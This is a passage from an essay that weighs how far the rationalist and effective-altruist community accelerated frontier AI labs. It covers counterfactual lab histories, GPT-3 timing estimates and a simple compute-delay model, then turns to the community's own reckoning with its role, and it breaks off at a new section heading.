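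The wish to look independent also discourages lab heads from crediting the rationalists. Altman, Hassabis and Dario Amodei publicly endorsed the idea of AI extinction risk when they signed a 2023 statement that reducing it should be a global priority. But a founder looks less like a visionary if he says a blogger persuaded him. Altman is the exception, though he praised Eliezer Yudkowsky knowing that Yudkowsky would not welcome it.

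Altman came closer to an explanation in November 2026, on the podcast of the Indian interviewer Raj Shamani. Shamani asked why so many of the people who began the AI boom, among them Musk, Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei, had left to build their own labs. Altman replied that the stakes are so high that people come to trust only themselves with the technology, according to Infobae's *Altman dijo que quienes dejaron OpenAI para crear laboratorios rivales* (2026). He said they think a rival's approach is bad and so cannot let the rival accumulate power. He was talking about people who had left him, though he named none of them. His answer also fairly describes his own email to Musk in May 2015. Asked why founding his own lab had reduced the risk, he said that several competing efforts were much better for the world than one.

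That reasoning depends on believing that the stakes are very high, and the rationalists and Bostrom contributed most to OpenAI by encouraging that belief, though Altman first became interested in AI through science fiction and a Stanford laboratory. Founders are fairly reliable about what first interested them, but much less so about what they could not have done without, because that depends on what investors, rivals and colleagues would have done otherwise. Legg can say that Kurzweil's book sent him back to university, but he knows little more than anyone else about whether Thiel or another investor in London or California would have funded DeepMind in 2010 without the Singularity Summit.

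## The case that frontier labs would have arisen anyway

When Sam Altman and Elon Musk announced OpenAI in December 2015, Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu had already spent three years competing to hire AI researchers. Hardly anyone involved in that competition had a connection to Eliezer Yudkowsky, the Singularity Institute or effective altruism. People who doubt that the rationalists mattered much argue from this that the technology and the money were coming anyway, and that labs much like today's would have followed, though no one can know this for certain.

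### Where the ingredients came from

Neural networks learn by adjusting millions or billions of numbers, which takes a lot of cheap arithmetic. Video gamers paid for most of the chip development that made this possible. Nvidia designed its graphics chips to draw many pixels at once, and in 2007 it released CUDA, software that lets programmers use those chips for other calculations, without neural networks in mind. In 2009 Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto told a large meeting of researchers to buy Nvidia cards, then asked the company for a free one, and it refused.

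Hinton's student Alex Krizhevsky trained AlexNet, the network that changed the field, on two gaming cards in his bedroom at his parents' house. TeamDay's *Hinton & Jeff Dean* quotes Hinton's joke that the university paid for the cards and the parents paid for the electricity. The network had 60 million adjustable numbers. Krizhevsky, Hinton and Ilya Sutskever entered it in the 2012 ImageNet contest, in which programs name the objects in photographs. AlexNet's five guesses included the right label about 84 per cent of the time, compared with about 74 per cent for the runner-up.

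The Chinese search company Baidu moved first. Sichuan University Library (2025) credits Kai Yu, who led its work on neural networks, with being the first to see what the result meant. He contacted Hinton that October and promised $1 million for research. Hinton found that other companies were interested too, and he reckoned that companies pay about ten times as much for an acquisition as for salaries, so he and his students set up a firm with no products in order to sell it. They held the auction in a casino at Lake Tahoe during that December's main machine-learning conference. DeepMind was the only bidder with ties to the Singularity movement.

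Large technology companies were already investing heavily in AI when OpenAI opened in December 2015. By that year, The Conversation noted, Hinton was at Google, Yann LeCun was running Facebook's AI research and Andrew Ng was running Baidu's. All three had belonged to a Canadian research programme that gave them time and money to work on neural networks before there was much commercial interest. *Million-dollar babies* (The Economist, 2016) reported that Google, Facebook, Microsoft, Baidu and other technology companies had spent some $8.5 billion on AI deals in 2015, four times as much as in 2010.

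| Date | Development | People responsible | Ties to the community at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | CUDA | Nvidia | None known |
| 2011 | Google Brain | Andrew Ng, Jeff Dean, Greg Corrado | None known |
| October 2012 | ImageNet result | Krizhevsky, Sutskever, Hinton | None known; Sutskever co-founded OpenAI in 2015 |
| December 2012 | Auction of Hinton's firm | Google, Microsoft, Baidu, DeepMind | DeepMind only |
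| 2013–14 | Baidu's deep-learning institute, then Ng's appointment | Kai Yu, Andrew Ng | None known |
| December 2013 | Facebook's AI lab | Yann LeCun | None; LeCun became a leading critic |
| June 2017 | The transformer | Eight researchers at Google | None known |

Several of these people had wanted to build learning machines for decades. Dean, who helped start Google Brain, wrote his 1990 undergraduate thesis on training neural networks with many processors at once (Jacobs, 2025, *Geoffrey Hinton and Jeff Dean in Conversation*). Ng said in 2015 that worrying about evil superintelligence was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Hinton came to fear AI and left Google in 2023 to talk about it freely, but this was more than ten years after the auction.

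The transformer also came from an ordinary commercial problem, as Google's researchers wanted better machine translation. Earlier language networks read a sentence one word at a time, so each step had to wait for the last. A transformer compares all the words with one another at once, so engineers can split the work among thousands of chips. This made it possible to improve language models by spending more money on them.

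The case also rests on research at Google and Baidu. By 2015, researchers at Google had trained networks to predict text, then adapted them to other tasks. In October 2018, four months after OpenAI's first GPT model, Google released BERT, which soon became the standard language model for researchers. In December 2017, a team at Baidu's laboratory in Silicon Valley reported that errors in translation, speech recognition and other tasks fall along a predictable curve as training data grows. OpenAI's more famous paper on scaling came out two years later. Dario Amodei, who co-wrote it, had worked at Baidu before he went to Google, and has said that he first saw the pattern in speech recognition at Baidu.

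Other companies were building increasingly large models before GPT-3. Nvidia trained one with 8.3 billion parameters in August 2019, Google one with 11 billion that October, and Microsoft one with 17 billion in February 2020. GPT-3, with 175 billion, followed in May. A month later Google described a translation model with 600 billion parameters, although it used only a small fraction of them for each word. Google must have started that work before it saw GPT-3. On this evidence, a participant in a December 2023 LessWrong discussion made the stronger claim that AI had arrived about as early as it could have at the level of investment it received.

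### The later entrants

Many more companies now build models close to the frontier, and most owe little to the rationalists.

- *Meta*, as Facebook became, released its first Llama model to researchers in February 2023. By July 2024 the largest Llama scored one point below Anthropic's best model on an index by the research group Epoch AI that combines many tests.
- *Mistral*, in Paris, was the work of three researchers from DeepMind and Meta. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, told The New York Times in 2024 that talk of AGI is about creating God, and that as an atheist he doesn't believe in it.
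- *DeepSeek* grew out of a Chinese hedge fund, High-Flyer, which spent about 1 billion yuan on an AI computer in 2021. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, says the goal is AGI. In January 2025 it released a reasoning model nearly as good as OpenAI's first.
- *xAI*, which Musk started in 2023, drew level with one of OpenAI's best models in July 2025. It is a poor example of independence, because Musk had come to the subject through DeepMind and Bostrom and hired from the existing labs.

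The strongest open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, now come from China. In late September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index with 58 points. Xiaomi claimed 46.3 for its best open model, according to SiliconANGLE, just ahead of models from two Chinese AI companies, Zhipu at 45 and Moonshot at 44. A gap of about 12 points is substantial, but a company whose main business is phones can now get that close to labs that have worked only on AI for years.

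These followers show that talent and money were widespread, and that people can train a large model without having read Yudkowsky. They are much weaker evidence about who would have gone first. A company that copies a working product already knows that it works, which is the most expensive thing to find out. DeepSeek and Meta could read OpenAI's papers, and Mistral's founders had learned their trade at other labs. Even High-Flyer bought its computer after GPT-3 appeared. Huawei, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the Korean firm Naver also came after GPT-3, each announcing a larger language model in the spring of 2021.

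Belief in AGI spread in the same way. In early 2023, a few months after ChatGPT, Song-Chun Zhu of Peking University urged the Chinese government to give AGI the priority it had once given to nuclear weapons. The best evidence that others would have developed frontier AI independently is therefore what companies did before 2020. That evidence suggests steady growth in model size, with no sign of the tenfold jump from Microsoft's model to GPT-3.

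### Google had the parts

Sichuan University Library's history of these years describes Baidu in a heading as once a centimetre away from ChatGPT. That holds only if whoever won Hinton's team would have built a similar chatbot. But Google won the team, invented the transformer, designed its own AI chips and owned DeepMind, and it still had no chatbot that the public could use in November 2022.

Google already had a chatbot called Meena, which two of its engineers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, described in January 2020. Google declined to release it. Shazeer and De Freitas left in 2021 to start their own company. Google continued with a successor, LaMDA, which became famous in 2022 when a Google engineer claimed it was sentient.

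Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said at a conference in October 2025 that Google would probably have released its own chatbot "a few months down the line" if OpenAI had not gone first (NDTV, *We Were Working On Chatbot Too*). He said the system still had many problems and people would not have been happy with Google for releasing it. He remained worried about errors after ChatGPT came out. Fortune (2023) reported his remark that people ask Google how much Tylenol to give a three-year-old, and that there is no room to get this wrong.

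"A few months" probably understates the delay. Google had been holding back a chatbot for almost three years when ChatGPT came out, and Pichai has an obvious reason to present OpenAI's lead as an accident of timing. He also said that ChatGPT excited him because "the window had shifted", meaning that the public would now accept an imperfect chatbot. If Google was waiting for that shift and OpenAI caused it, Google would have waited longer without OpenAI. Google opened its chatbot Bard less than four months after ChatGPT, but only after what City AM's *Google boss Pichai admits OpenAI won the first round* describes as a "code red" that moved several teams onto AI.

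Pichai's comparison with YouTube and Instagram supports this case. Google was working on video search in 2006 when YouTube "came out of nowhere", and Instagram later surprised Facebook in the same way. Small companies often release a new product before large ones because they have less to lose, and YouTube's founders did not need beliefs about humanity's future to do so.

Richard Ngo argues in *What just happened?* that the main candidates to launch a chatbot in OpenAI's place were also researchers with alignment motives, presumably at Anthropic and DeepMind. He overlooks Shazeer and De Freitas, whose company, Character.AI, opened its chatbot to the public in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT. Meta had put one online that August. Neither caused nearly as much excitement as ChatGPT, because ChatGPT was much more useful, but they show that the idea of releasing a chatbot was not limited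 to people who worried about AI.

Google seems to have had no one in charge who thought that scaling a language model might lead to AGI. DeepMind's founders wanted AGI, but Ngo, who joined in 2018, recalls that almost nobody there except Shane Legg was sympathetic to this view. Legg's AGI team consisted mostly of engineers because too few research scientists wanted to work on the subject. At OpenAI, Amodei wrote a long, unpublished document in about 2018 arguing that progress came mostly from a "big blob of compute". Ngo notes that Amodei wrongly expected AGI to have arrived by now. A company that weighed the evidence more soberly in 2019 might have decided to spend less.

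### The "believers"

The strongest general version of this reply came from a LessWrong comment in December 2023. Another member had urged OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic to shut down, and the commenter was answering the usual objection that new labs would simply take their place. He argued that the leaders of all three labs were believers who had accepted the early arguments about AI risk and decided to build AGI when the rest of the field avoided the word and there was no profit in it. He said no other large organisation had a serious plan for reaching AGI, although some had begun to use the term because it was fashionable. If the three labs closed, he argued, other companies would keep building bigger chatbots for money and might reach AGI indirectly "a few decades" later.

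A critic cited the telephone, which more than one person invented. The commenter replied that the right comparison was the Manhattan Project. He argued that a lone inventor can stumble on a light bulb, but AGI needs skilled people, billions of dollars, a leader who can organise them, and a vision that most sensible people consider absurd, all in the same place. He called this a strong view, weakly held.

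Other readers pointed to Meta and to Inflection, a start-up that promised to train models a hundred times larger than GPT-4. They also expected the staff of the closed labs to start new ones, and one recalled that the break-up of Standard Oil had led to better drilling. The commenter replied that Meta could not match GPT-4 even with all its resources, that Inflection only wanted to build bigger models, and that the scattered staff would struggle to raise money for anything as remote as AGI.

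As a forecast, this has held up poorly. Meta caught up with GPT-4 seven months later, and DeepSeek, whose founder believes in AGI and has no known ties to the rationalists, took a little over a year to get close to the frontier. Enlarging language models also turned out to be much less of a detour than he supposed. Companies added reasoning training to the same kind of model and kept making rapid progress.

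His argument works better for the years before ChatGPT, when few people believed in AGI and the labs were hard to replace. In 2010 DeepMind's founders could find almost no investor who would listen, and in 2015 few companies would have announced that they meant to build AGI. Once ChatGPT had millions of users, anyone could see that the models worked, and a company no longer needed to believe in AGI to justify building its own.

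### Karen Hao and the opposite of inevitable

Karen Hao, who has no sympathy for the believers, reaches a similar conclusion. In *Empire of AI* (2025), her history of the company, she writes that "everything OpenAI did was the opposite of inevitable" and attributes its course to its billionaire backers, its unusual ideology, and Altman's ambition and talent for raising money. In her view, its huge models and the race that followed could only have come from where they did. Wink (2025) highlights a Chinese researcher who told Hao that nobody outside Silicon Valley would have received more than $1 billion without a clear purpose.

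Hao disputes an argument that Altman has used since his first email to Musk, that if AI is inevitable, whoever builds it is only choosing to do it well and so bears much less responsibility. She cites the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, who conclude from a thousand years of history that technologies advance because people collectively believe they are worth advancing. A blogger who otherwise records many of her points called this "confused" in *Empires of AI by Karen Hao thoughts*. Her argument leaves out where those beliefs come from. Nobody had to persuade Google to bid for Hinton's firm, because Google could see the ImageNet scores.

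Ngo also thinks Hao is wrong. He agrees with her that OpenAI's talk of safety backfired, but says she does not take Moore's law seriously enough. As computing gets cheaper, a model that only OpenAI would pay for in 2020 later becomes affordable for cautious companies, then for universities. This refutes her claim that such models "could only ever have arisen" at OpenAI, which Google's 600-billion-parameter model had already partly refuted.

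But falling prices do not say how soon. Suppose the cost of computing halves every two years, and a cautious company will spend only a tenth of what OpenAI spent on a model. Its wait is

2 × log₂(10) ≈ 6.6 years

Better methods or a decision to spend more would shorten this delay. Outside estimates put a single training run for a model of GPT-3's size at around $5 million, which Google could easily have afforded in 2020, so lack of money did not stop it. Hao's claim is well supported if it is only that the pace after 2019 depended on people who were willing to bet on larger models before the evidence forced them to.

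### What simultaneous discovery can tell us

Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for a telephone on the same day in February 1876. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 discoveries and inventions made independently by two or more people. It seems that when the necessary knowledge and materials exist, someone will put them together, so the loss of any single inventor would hardly have mattered. The research behind modern AI fits this pattern well, since several groups arrived at backpropagation (the main method for training neural networks), at text prediction as a way of preparing a model for other tasks, and at the finding that performance improves regularly with scale.

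The list is biased, though, because Ogburn and Thomas could only count inventions that somebody made, not those that were possible for decades but that nobody pursued. Wheeled suitcases did not catch on until the 1970s, long after people had both suitcases and wheels. Discoveries counted as simultaneous can also have been made years apart. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace presented natural selection together in 1858, but Darwin had worked it out about twenty years earlier. If Darwin had published at once, the idea would have appeared about twenty years sooner, even though Wallace would have reached it without him.

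Expensive projects follow yet another pattern. After German chemists split the uranium atom in 1938, physicists in half a dozen countries understood that a bomb might be possible, but only the United States built one during the war. The Soviet Union tested its own in 1949, helped by stolen designs and the knowledge that a bomb worked. Fear of a German bomb had driven the American project, but Germany turned out not to be close to building one. There is an uncomfortable parallel with Altman and Musk, who founded OpenAI out of fear of Google.

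Electric cars are probably the closest parallel. One participant in the LessWrong discussion used them to argue for inevitability, since falling battery prices would eventually have made them competitive. But Tesla sold them before most carmakers wanted to, lost money for years, and drew the others into the market. Without Tesla, drivers would still have started buying electric cars, but perhaps later and in smaller numbers.

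### Which steps someone else would have taken

Almost all of the technical groundwork would probably have been laid without the rationalist community. Chips, the ImageNet result, the hiring boom and the transformer owed nothing to the community, and the research that followed had close parallels at Google and Baidu. Money would have been available without the community for AI in general from the end of 2012, and for large language models from the end of 2022. By then, removing any one lab would have changed who led the race more than whether there was one. RLHF would mostly have been developed anyway too, though the version that made ChatGPT usable might have taken longer.

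Four steps are much harder to imagine anyone else taking. DeepMind's founders had no obvious alternative source for their first $2 million in 2010. OpenAI, a non-profit with a pledge of $1 billion and an openly stated aim of building AGI, had no equivalent in 2015, and its founders would probably not have created it without the fear of human extinction. The tenfold jump to GPT-3 in 2020 depended on a few people at OpenAI who were more confident in scaling than the evidence justified, although only some of them had ties to the community and Google was moving in the same direction. Finally, releasing ChatGPT in November 2022 took a company that could risk embarrassment. Anthropic might have released a similar chatbot, and so might Character.AI with a better model, but Google would probably have kept waiting.

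## How many years the speed-up might amount to

No one seems to have carefully estimated how much sooner AGI will arrive because of the rationalist community. There are many guesses, mostly from LessWrong comment threads, and one careful study of how early a single model, GPT-3, appeared. The guesses range from a few days to forty years, partly because people are answering different questions.

The smallest estimates are for one person's work or one product. Paul Christiano's "few days" for his own work at OpenAI comes from a footnote to *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He guesses there that he was among the hundred people who did most to speed up AI, but not the top ten, and that he raised the pace by a few tenths of a per cent. Three tenths of a per cent of four years is about four days. His estimate of one to four weeks for ChatGPT's release rests on a guess that raising total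 AI investment by 2 to 5 per cent would bring AGI forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if the rise lasted a single year. Oliver Habryka's higher estimate rests partly on counting each dollar of that extra investment as three to five times as effective as ordinary AI spending.

Adding such figures together does not give the effect of the whole community. One commenter on Christiano's essay gave the example of two founders who could not have started a company without each other. Each founder gets credit for the whole company, so adding their contributions counts it twice. A commenter in another discussion pointed out the opposite mistake of counting the research of people worried about AI but leaving out the labs they helped to found. Christiano's figure of a few days is for a researcher at a lab that already existed.

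### Six months or more than ten years

The larger figures come mainly from the discussion under Habryka's announcement that the Lightcone offices were closing. One commenter remembered a conversation in which the effect Habryka called "quite large" had sounded like more than a decade, and asked whether he had meant that or something between six months and four years.

The commenter could see how the community might have given AGI research a ten-year head start. People who cared about AGI founded labs early, and those labs made it respectable to spend millions of dollars training general models, which brought forward the demand for better chips and methods. But the commenter thought this affected when the research started much more than when it would reach AGI. Without the community, computing would still have become cheaper, until someone tried a large model and convinced an investor. Latecomers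 with better hardware would then have made the easy discoveries quickly. Even if the head start was ten years, the commenter expected a world without the community to reach AGI less than four years after ours.

One participant replied that an average speed-up of a decade would be extreme, and gave perhaps a 3 per cent chance that people close to the rationalists had sped things up by more than that. They said someone would try today's methods within ten years unless hardware stopped improving. Another participant, angry about what had happened, put the speed-up at about five years. Someone else had assumed 10 to 40 years and was surprised that anyone thought it was so small. None of them showed a calculation for their estimates.

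A later comment, written after OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in 2024, suggested that AGI would come five to ten years later if OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind all stopped. The commenter argued that many researchers had played with the idea behind o1, but companies invested heavily in it only after OpenAI showed that it worked, and that everyone else was imitating the three labs or following a dead end. The o1 example is also evidence for a shorter delay, because DeepSeek had a model nearly as good within months. The estimate also covers only what would happen if the labs stopped once their methods were widely known, not what would have happened if nobody had founded them.

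### The estimate for GPT-3

The most careful work concerns GPT-3. In *Drivers of large language model diffusion*, Cottier (2022) combined three estimates of when experts would have expected a model like it, given what they knew just before OpenAI published it in May 2020.

- The average trend in computing power used for training pointed to June 2022, 25 months later. Cottier gave this a weight of 30 per cent, because the largest models always run ahead of the average.
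- Models that used ten times as much computing power as the trend were common. Allowing for this, GPT-3 was only about 2 months early. This answer got 50 per cent.
- A researcher who had trained large models at a safety lab thought GPT-3 had pushed other labs in this direction about a year early. This got 20 per cent.

The weighted average is

0.3 × 25 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 12 ≈ 11 months

Cottier was 90 per cent confident that the true figure lay between 5 and 17 months, though he said the range should probably be wider because the first two answers rely on the same data. The result depends heavily on how the answers are weighted, since they range from 2 to 25 months.

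Cottier also estimated that knowing about GPT-3 sped up similar work at DeepMind and Google by six months, with a range of 1 to 18 months. Geoffrey Irving told him that DeepMind had started enlarging its language models before GPT-3 came out, but that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, Cottier's summary for Rethink Priorities, gives the same estimate and range for how long another developer would have taken to discover GPT-3's abilities or the scaling laws behind them if OpenAI had published neither.

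These figures are probably too low for the community as a whole. Cottier took DeepMind's existence as given, but DeepMind might have started years later without the Singularity Summit. His estimate also covers only GPT-3, and getting GPT-3 six months sooner does not necessarily mean getting AGI six months sooner.

### A simple model of the delay

A model can show how a late start turns into a late arrival. The one below is illustrative, and its numbers are round.

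Suppose that the computing power used to train the largest AI model grows slowly until investors take notice, and quickly afterwards. Let *s* and *g* be the slow and fast growth rates on a logarithmic scale. Investors notice in year 0 in our world, and *d* years later in the counterfactual world. A given capability needs a fixed amount of computing power, which is *K* above the year 0 level on the same scale.

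Our world gets there after *K/g* years. The other world climbs *s × d* during its slow years and does the rest at the fast rate, so it arrives after *d + (K − s × d)/g* years. The difference is

delay = d × (1 − s/g)

The delay does not depend on *K*, the capability's own requirement, so every capability the other world reaches after its take-off is late by the same amount.

Now suppose computing power doubles each year before investors notice and grows fivefold each year afterwards, and *d* is four years. Then *s/g* is log 2 / log 5, or about 0.43, and the delay is about 2.3 years. After four years, the other world's largest model uses 16 times as much computing power as at the start, a level our world reached after 1.7 years. The delay is shorter than four years because computing power in the other world also grows before investors notice.

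The speed-up shrinks further if the latecomers can catch up. They may be able to grow faster than the pioneers did, because chips have improved in the meantime and the latecomers have spent little so far. When they start, our world is using 39 times as much computing power (625 against 16). If their computing power grows tenfold a year, that ratio halves every year, and they draw level after about 5.3 years, which is 9.3 years after our take-off.

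| Year in which our world reaches a capability | Delay without catch-up | Delay with catch-up |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3 years | 2.2 years |
| 4 | 2.3 years | 1.6 years |
| 6 | 2.3 years | 1.0 year |
| 8 | 2.3 years | 0.4 years |
| 10 | 2.3 years | none |

This is close to what the first Lightcone commenter had in mind. Without catch-up, a ten-year head start gives a delay of 5.7 years. With tenfold growth, the delay is less than four years for anything our world reaches at least ten years after its take-off.

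*The Counterfactual Quiet AGI Timeline*, a short story on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the same course of events. In it, Eliezer Yudkowsky never speaks to the founders, nobody starts DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic, and companies use language models for years as dull office software. When someone finally tries much larger models, one the size of GPT-4 costs a few million dollars to train instead of a hundred million or more. By 2027 that world has mostly caught up with *AI 2027*, a well-known forecast of very rapid progress. The story comes with a disclaimer that it is not evidence. Its catch-up also relies on an invented event, in which ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, licenses its technology to several other firms during the pandemic. Without those licences, the latecomers might have had the money but been unable to buy enough chips.

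### Which numbers are measured

The fast rate has the best support. Cottier read points off a chart by Epoch AI, which tracks the computing power used to train published models. The chart's trend line for language models rises from about 4 × 10^17 arithmetic operations in September 2014 to 10^22 in January 2020, or roughly 6.5 times a year. Using 6.5 instead of 5 raises the delay only from 2.3 years to 2.5.

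The slow rate is partly a guess, because it describes hypothetical spending. If spending had stayed constant and only chips had improved, with performance doubling every two years, the delay would be 3.1 years.

Tenfold catch-up growth is more speculative. Cottier estimates that GPT-3's final training run cost about $12 million, and that Meta's replica two years later cost $1.7 million, about a seventh as much. Latecomers do save a lot, but part of this saving came from newer Nvidia chips. Nvidia designed those chips with neural networks in mind, and might have improved them more slowly if fewer people had been buying chips for AI.

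The delay is proportional to *d*, which is the most important input and the one with the least evidence. One way to test a claimed speed-up is to work out what *d* it requires. Without catch-up, a five-year delay requires investors to notice AI almost nine years later than they did, and a ten-year delay requires more than seventeen. If investors noticed in 2012, when a neural network won the image-recognition contest, a ten-year delay would mean they had otherwise ignored AI until nearly 2030. That is very hard to believe, because the community played no part in the contest result and large companies were bidding for the winners within weeks. If investors noticed only when ChatGPT came out, they would have had to ignore AI until about 2040.

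Setting *d* to Cottier's six months gives a delay of three to four months, and his full range of 1 to 18 months gives a few weeks to ten months. So if computing power determines the pace of progress, the model's results fit a speed-up of months or a few years much better than one of a decade.

### If algorithms set the pace

That conclusion depends on computing power being what limits AI progress. A commenter in another LessWrong discussion, about whether people criticise OpenAI too much, described two extreme cases. In the first, AGI arrives when computing gets cheap enough, whatever any lab does, so OpenAI brings forward the early models but not AGI. In the second, AGI needs a series of discoveries that people must make roughly in order, such as the transformer, RLHF and the decision to train much larger models, so anyone who makes one early brings forward everything that follows.

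Both cases fit the formula. In the first, progress is equally fast before and after investors notice, so *s* equals *g* and the delay is zero. In the second, if nobody outside the labs is looking for the next discovery, *s* is zero and the delay is the full four years. There is also no catch-up, because cheap chips do not help people who lack the idea.

The commenter thought the real world was closer to the second case, and guessed that without OpenAI's bets on scaling and RLHF, someone else would have developed a product like ChatGPT three to seven years later. Another participant thought Google was only about six months from releasing its own. If *d* is three to seven years, the computing model gives a delay of 1.7 to 4 years. In the second case, the delay would be the full three to seven years.

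Cottier's research for Rethink Priorities offers some support for the second case. He concluded that DeepMind and Google already had the engineers, data and computing power to build a model like GPT-3, and mainly lacked the insight that it would be so useful. But he estimated that they would probably have reached that insight within about six months, with 18 months at the top of his range. A missing idea delays a field for long only if few people are close to finding it, and in 2020 several large teams were close.

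Most progress depends on both computing power and better methods. Suppose better methods cut the computing power a capability needs to a third each year, whether or not investors have noticed. Both worlds share that progress, so the delay in the four-year example falls from 2.3 years to 1.4. If methods instead improve by a factor of 1.5 a year before investors notice and 3 a year afterward, the delay is 2.4 years.

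### If early progress speeds later progress

A third complication is that progress can speed up later progress, because better AI helps researchers and early products attract money, staff and chip factories. In a discussion of how a careful AI lab could help, one commenter estimated that Anthropic's existence had already brought AGI three to five months closer, mostly by leading OpenAI to release ChatGPT and GPT-4 sooner. The commenter argued that because of these compounding effects, releasing a product some months early brings AGI forward by at least as many months. Their opponent replied that the leading labs already had enough money to work at nearly full speed in the months between the two releases. Investors might also respond mainly to how good the best model is, in which case GPT-4 would have attracted about as much money without ChatGPT before it.

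If the speed of progress depends only on how good AI already is, the latecomers get the same help when they reach the same point, so they stay 2.3 years behind even though progress compounds. The delay grows only if the early start provides something they can't get by reaching that point, such as a larger chip industry or more trained engineers. Suppose that without these the latecomers grow fourfold a year where the pioneers grew fivefold. A capability that our world reaches in year 10 then arrives 3.6 years late in theirs, and later capabilities are delayed even more.

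Timing matters most if AI at some point begins to improve itself rapidly, because any delay remaining at that point carries over to everything afterwards. On the assumptions in the table, the other world would reach self-improving AI a year later than ours if we reached it in year 6, but no later if we reached it in year 10. If the count starts in 2012, the other world would have caught up in 2021. If it starts with GPT-3 in 2020, the other world would still be about a year behind in 2026 and would not catch up until late in the decade.

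## How rationalists have judged their own part

Rationalists accused one another of speeding up AI long before anyone estimated by how many years. In 2017, Ben Hoffman argued that Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI amounted to an endorsement, but he won little support. Adam Shimi, an alignment researcher, criticized the community's attitude to the labs some time before ChatGPT and also met resistance. Richard Ngo went back to Shimi's post in 2026 and found that he had strongly downvoted it. He writes in *What just happened?* that the discovery horrified him and that he had probably been afraid of alienating OpenAI.

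The fear had some basis, since a lab is less likely to hire its critics, and anyone who expected OpenAI to build AGI regardless would want it to employ people who worried about the danger. But outsiders could take the silence for approval. Ngo's example is Paul Christiano, whose thoughtful writing on alignment made OpenAI look more trustworthy. Ngo could find no public criticism of the company from Christiano's years there, only praise for its safety team. Ngo adds that he did no better himself when he worked at OpenAI.

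DeepMind managed its researchers' public statements more directly. A reader who joined its communications and policy staff in 2018 recalled that the company had a standard answer for researchers who were asked about human extinction. They were to call such talk science-fiction alarmism, say that DeepMind's AI would be "safe by design", and move on to health or climate. The reader blamed middle managers who did not understand how near AGI might be, and said it took months of internal argument to relax the rule.

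### Yudkowsky's verdict on OpenAI

In 2021, Eliezer Yudkowsky complained that OpenAI's launch had ruined humanity's chances. He objected mainly to the idea behind it. Elon Musk had once compared building AI to summoning a demon, and Yudkowsky accused him of then persuading people that everyone should have their own demon, which made anyone who wanted fewer demons look like someone who wanted to keep them all. Yudkowsky has also told an interviewer that he did his crying in 2015, which one LessWrong reader takes to be about OpenAI.

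The best objection is that by 2015 little was left of the spirit of cooperation that Yudkowsky thought Musk had destroyed. Google and Facebook were already competing for researchers, and in 2008 Shane Legg had rejected Yudkowsky's advice to wait.

Yudkowsky had also helped start DeepMind, the first of these labs. Sebastian Mallaby, who interviewed Peter Thiel for his history of DeepMind, reports that Yudkowsky's endorsement mattered a lot to Thiel. The two had known each other for about six years, and Yudkowsky had never recommended a company to him before. Legg remembers Yudkowsky describing DeepMind's founders as some of the smartest people in AI. Yudkowsky therefore did more than introduce the founders to Thiel, though recommending a team whose founders feared AGI was reasonable in 2010. Ngo lists him among several influential figures who have not published a proper account of their own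 part.

### MIRI stops publishing

In November 2018, Nate Soares, the director of Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, announced that it would keep most of its new research private. He worried that an insight into how minds work might help someone build AGI sooner. He also thought researchers would think more freely if they did not have to consider whether each idea was safe to publish.

Ngo praises the decision as a rare case of an organisation giving up prestige for its principles. Sam Marks of Anthropic thinks secrecy of this kind holds back science, because other researchers cannot check or build on the results. He also thinks that alignment research and capabilities research keep raising the same questions, so a researcher who avoids one will do the other badly.

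MIRI probably withheld little that a lab could have used. At the end of 2020 it reported that its private research had made much less progress than it had hoped. By then OpenAI had published GPT-3, which was not based on MIRI's mathematics. MIRI's secrecy could not slow down a method that others were developing openly.

### Closing the Lightcone offices

In early 2023, Ben Pace announced that the Lightcone offices in Berkeley, which he ran with Oliver Habryka, would close by the end of March so that Lightcone could reconsider its relationship with effective altruism and the AI-safety field. One reason was Habryka's belief that this community had helped to found all three leading labs. He also thought that many people doing alignment research mainly wanted the field to look respectable, and the collapse of Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX two months earlier had shaken his trust in its leaders.

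Some readers reacted more to his doubts about the whole enterprise than to his claim about timelines. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader from outside the AI-risk world found it chilling that someone at its centre did not know whether he was doing harm.

The longest argument there was about motives. Habryka accused William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, of repeatedly trading integrity for popularity and prestige. A defender replied that MacAskill found public leadership stressful and did it out of duty. Habryka answered that both could be true, because most people who chase prestige do so because they think it will help them do good. He saw little point in asking whether someone meant well, since almost everyone has a story in which they do. He later withdrew some details after talking to MacAskill, but stood by the general criticism. The argument matters for the AI labs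 too, because people usually defend the founders' actions by pointing to their sincerity.

Lightcone continued to rely on the community's money. It had spent about $3 million on the offices in 2022. Jaan Tallinn, who had led Anthropic's first funding round, had also lent it about $16.5 million to buy a run-down Berkeley hotel, which it turned into a venue for retreats and conferences. But Habryka became choosier about guests. In 2026 he wrote that in his circle, having worked at a lab, especially on capabilities, counted seriously against a person.

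### Mechanize

In April 2025 Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett left the research group Epoch AI to found Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate all work. It builds simulated workplaces where AI models can practise job tasks. Open Philanthropy had largely funded Epoch, and donors and readers had regarded that money as support for safety.

Habryka and others were angry, and took the new company as confirmation that Epoch's research had been helping people build more capable AI all along. Epoch had lost some trust a few months earlier, when it emerged that OpenAI had paid for its difficult mathematics test, FrontierMath. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known this.

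Mechanize's founders had not hidden their opinions. Barnett had argued publicly that slowing AI down would cause deaths, because people now living would miss the medical progress it could bring. Taking a research job does not commit someone to sharing a donor's worries for ever, and Epoch's published data was as useful to regulators as to companies. These points are a fair defence of the three founders but a weaker one of the funders, who had assumed that people who study AI progress carefully would want less of it.

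The protests did not stop the company. Later that year it published an essay arguing that full automation is inevitable, and that people can choose only whether to hasten it themselves or let others do so. Sam Altman had made much the same argument in his 2015 email to Musk.

### Ngo's charge

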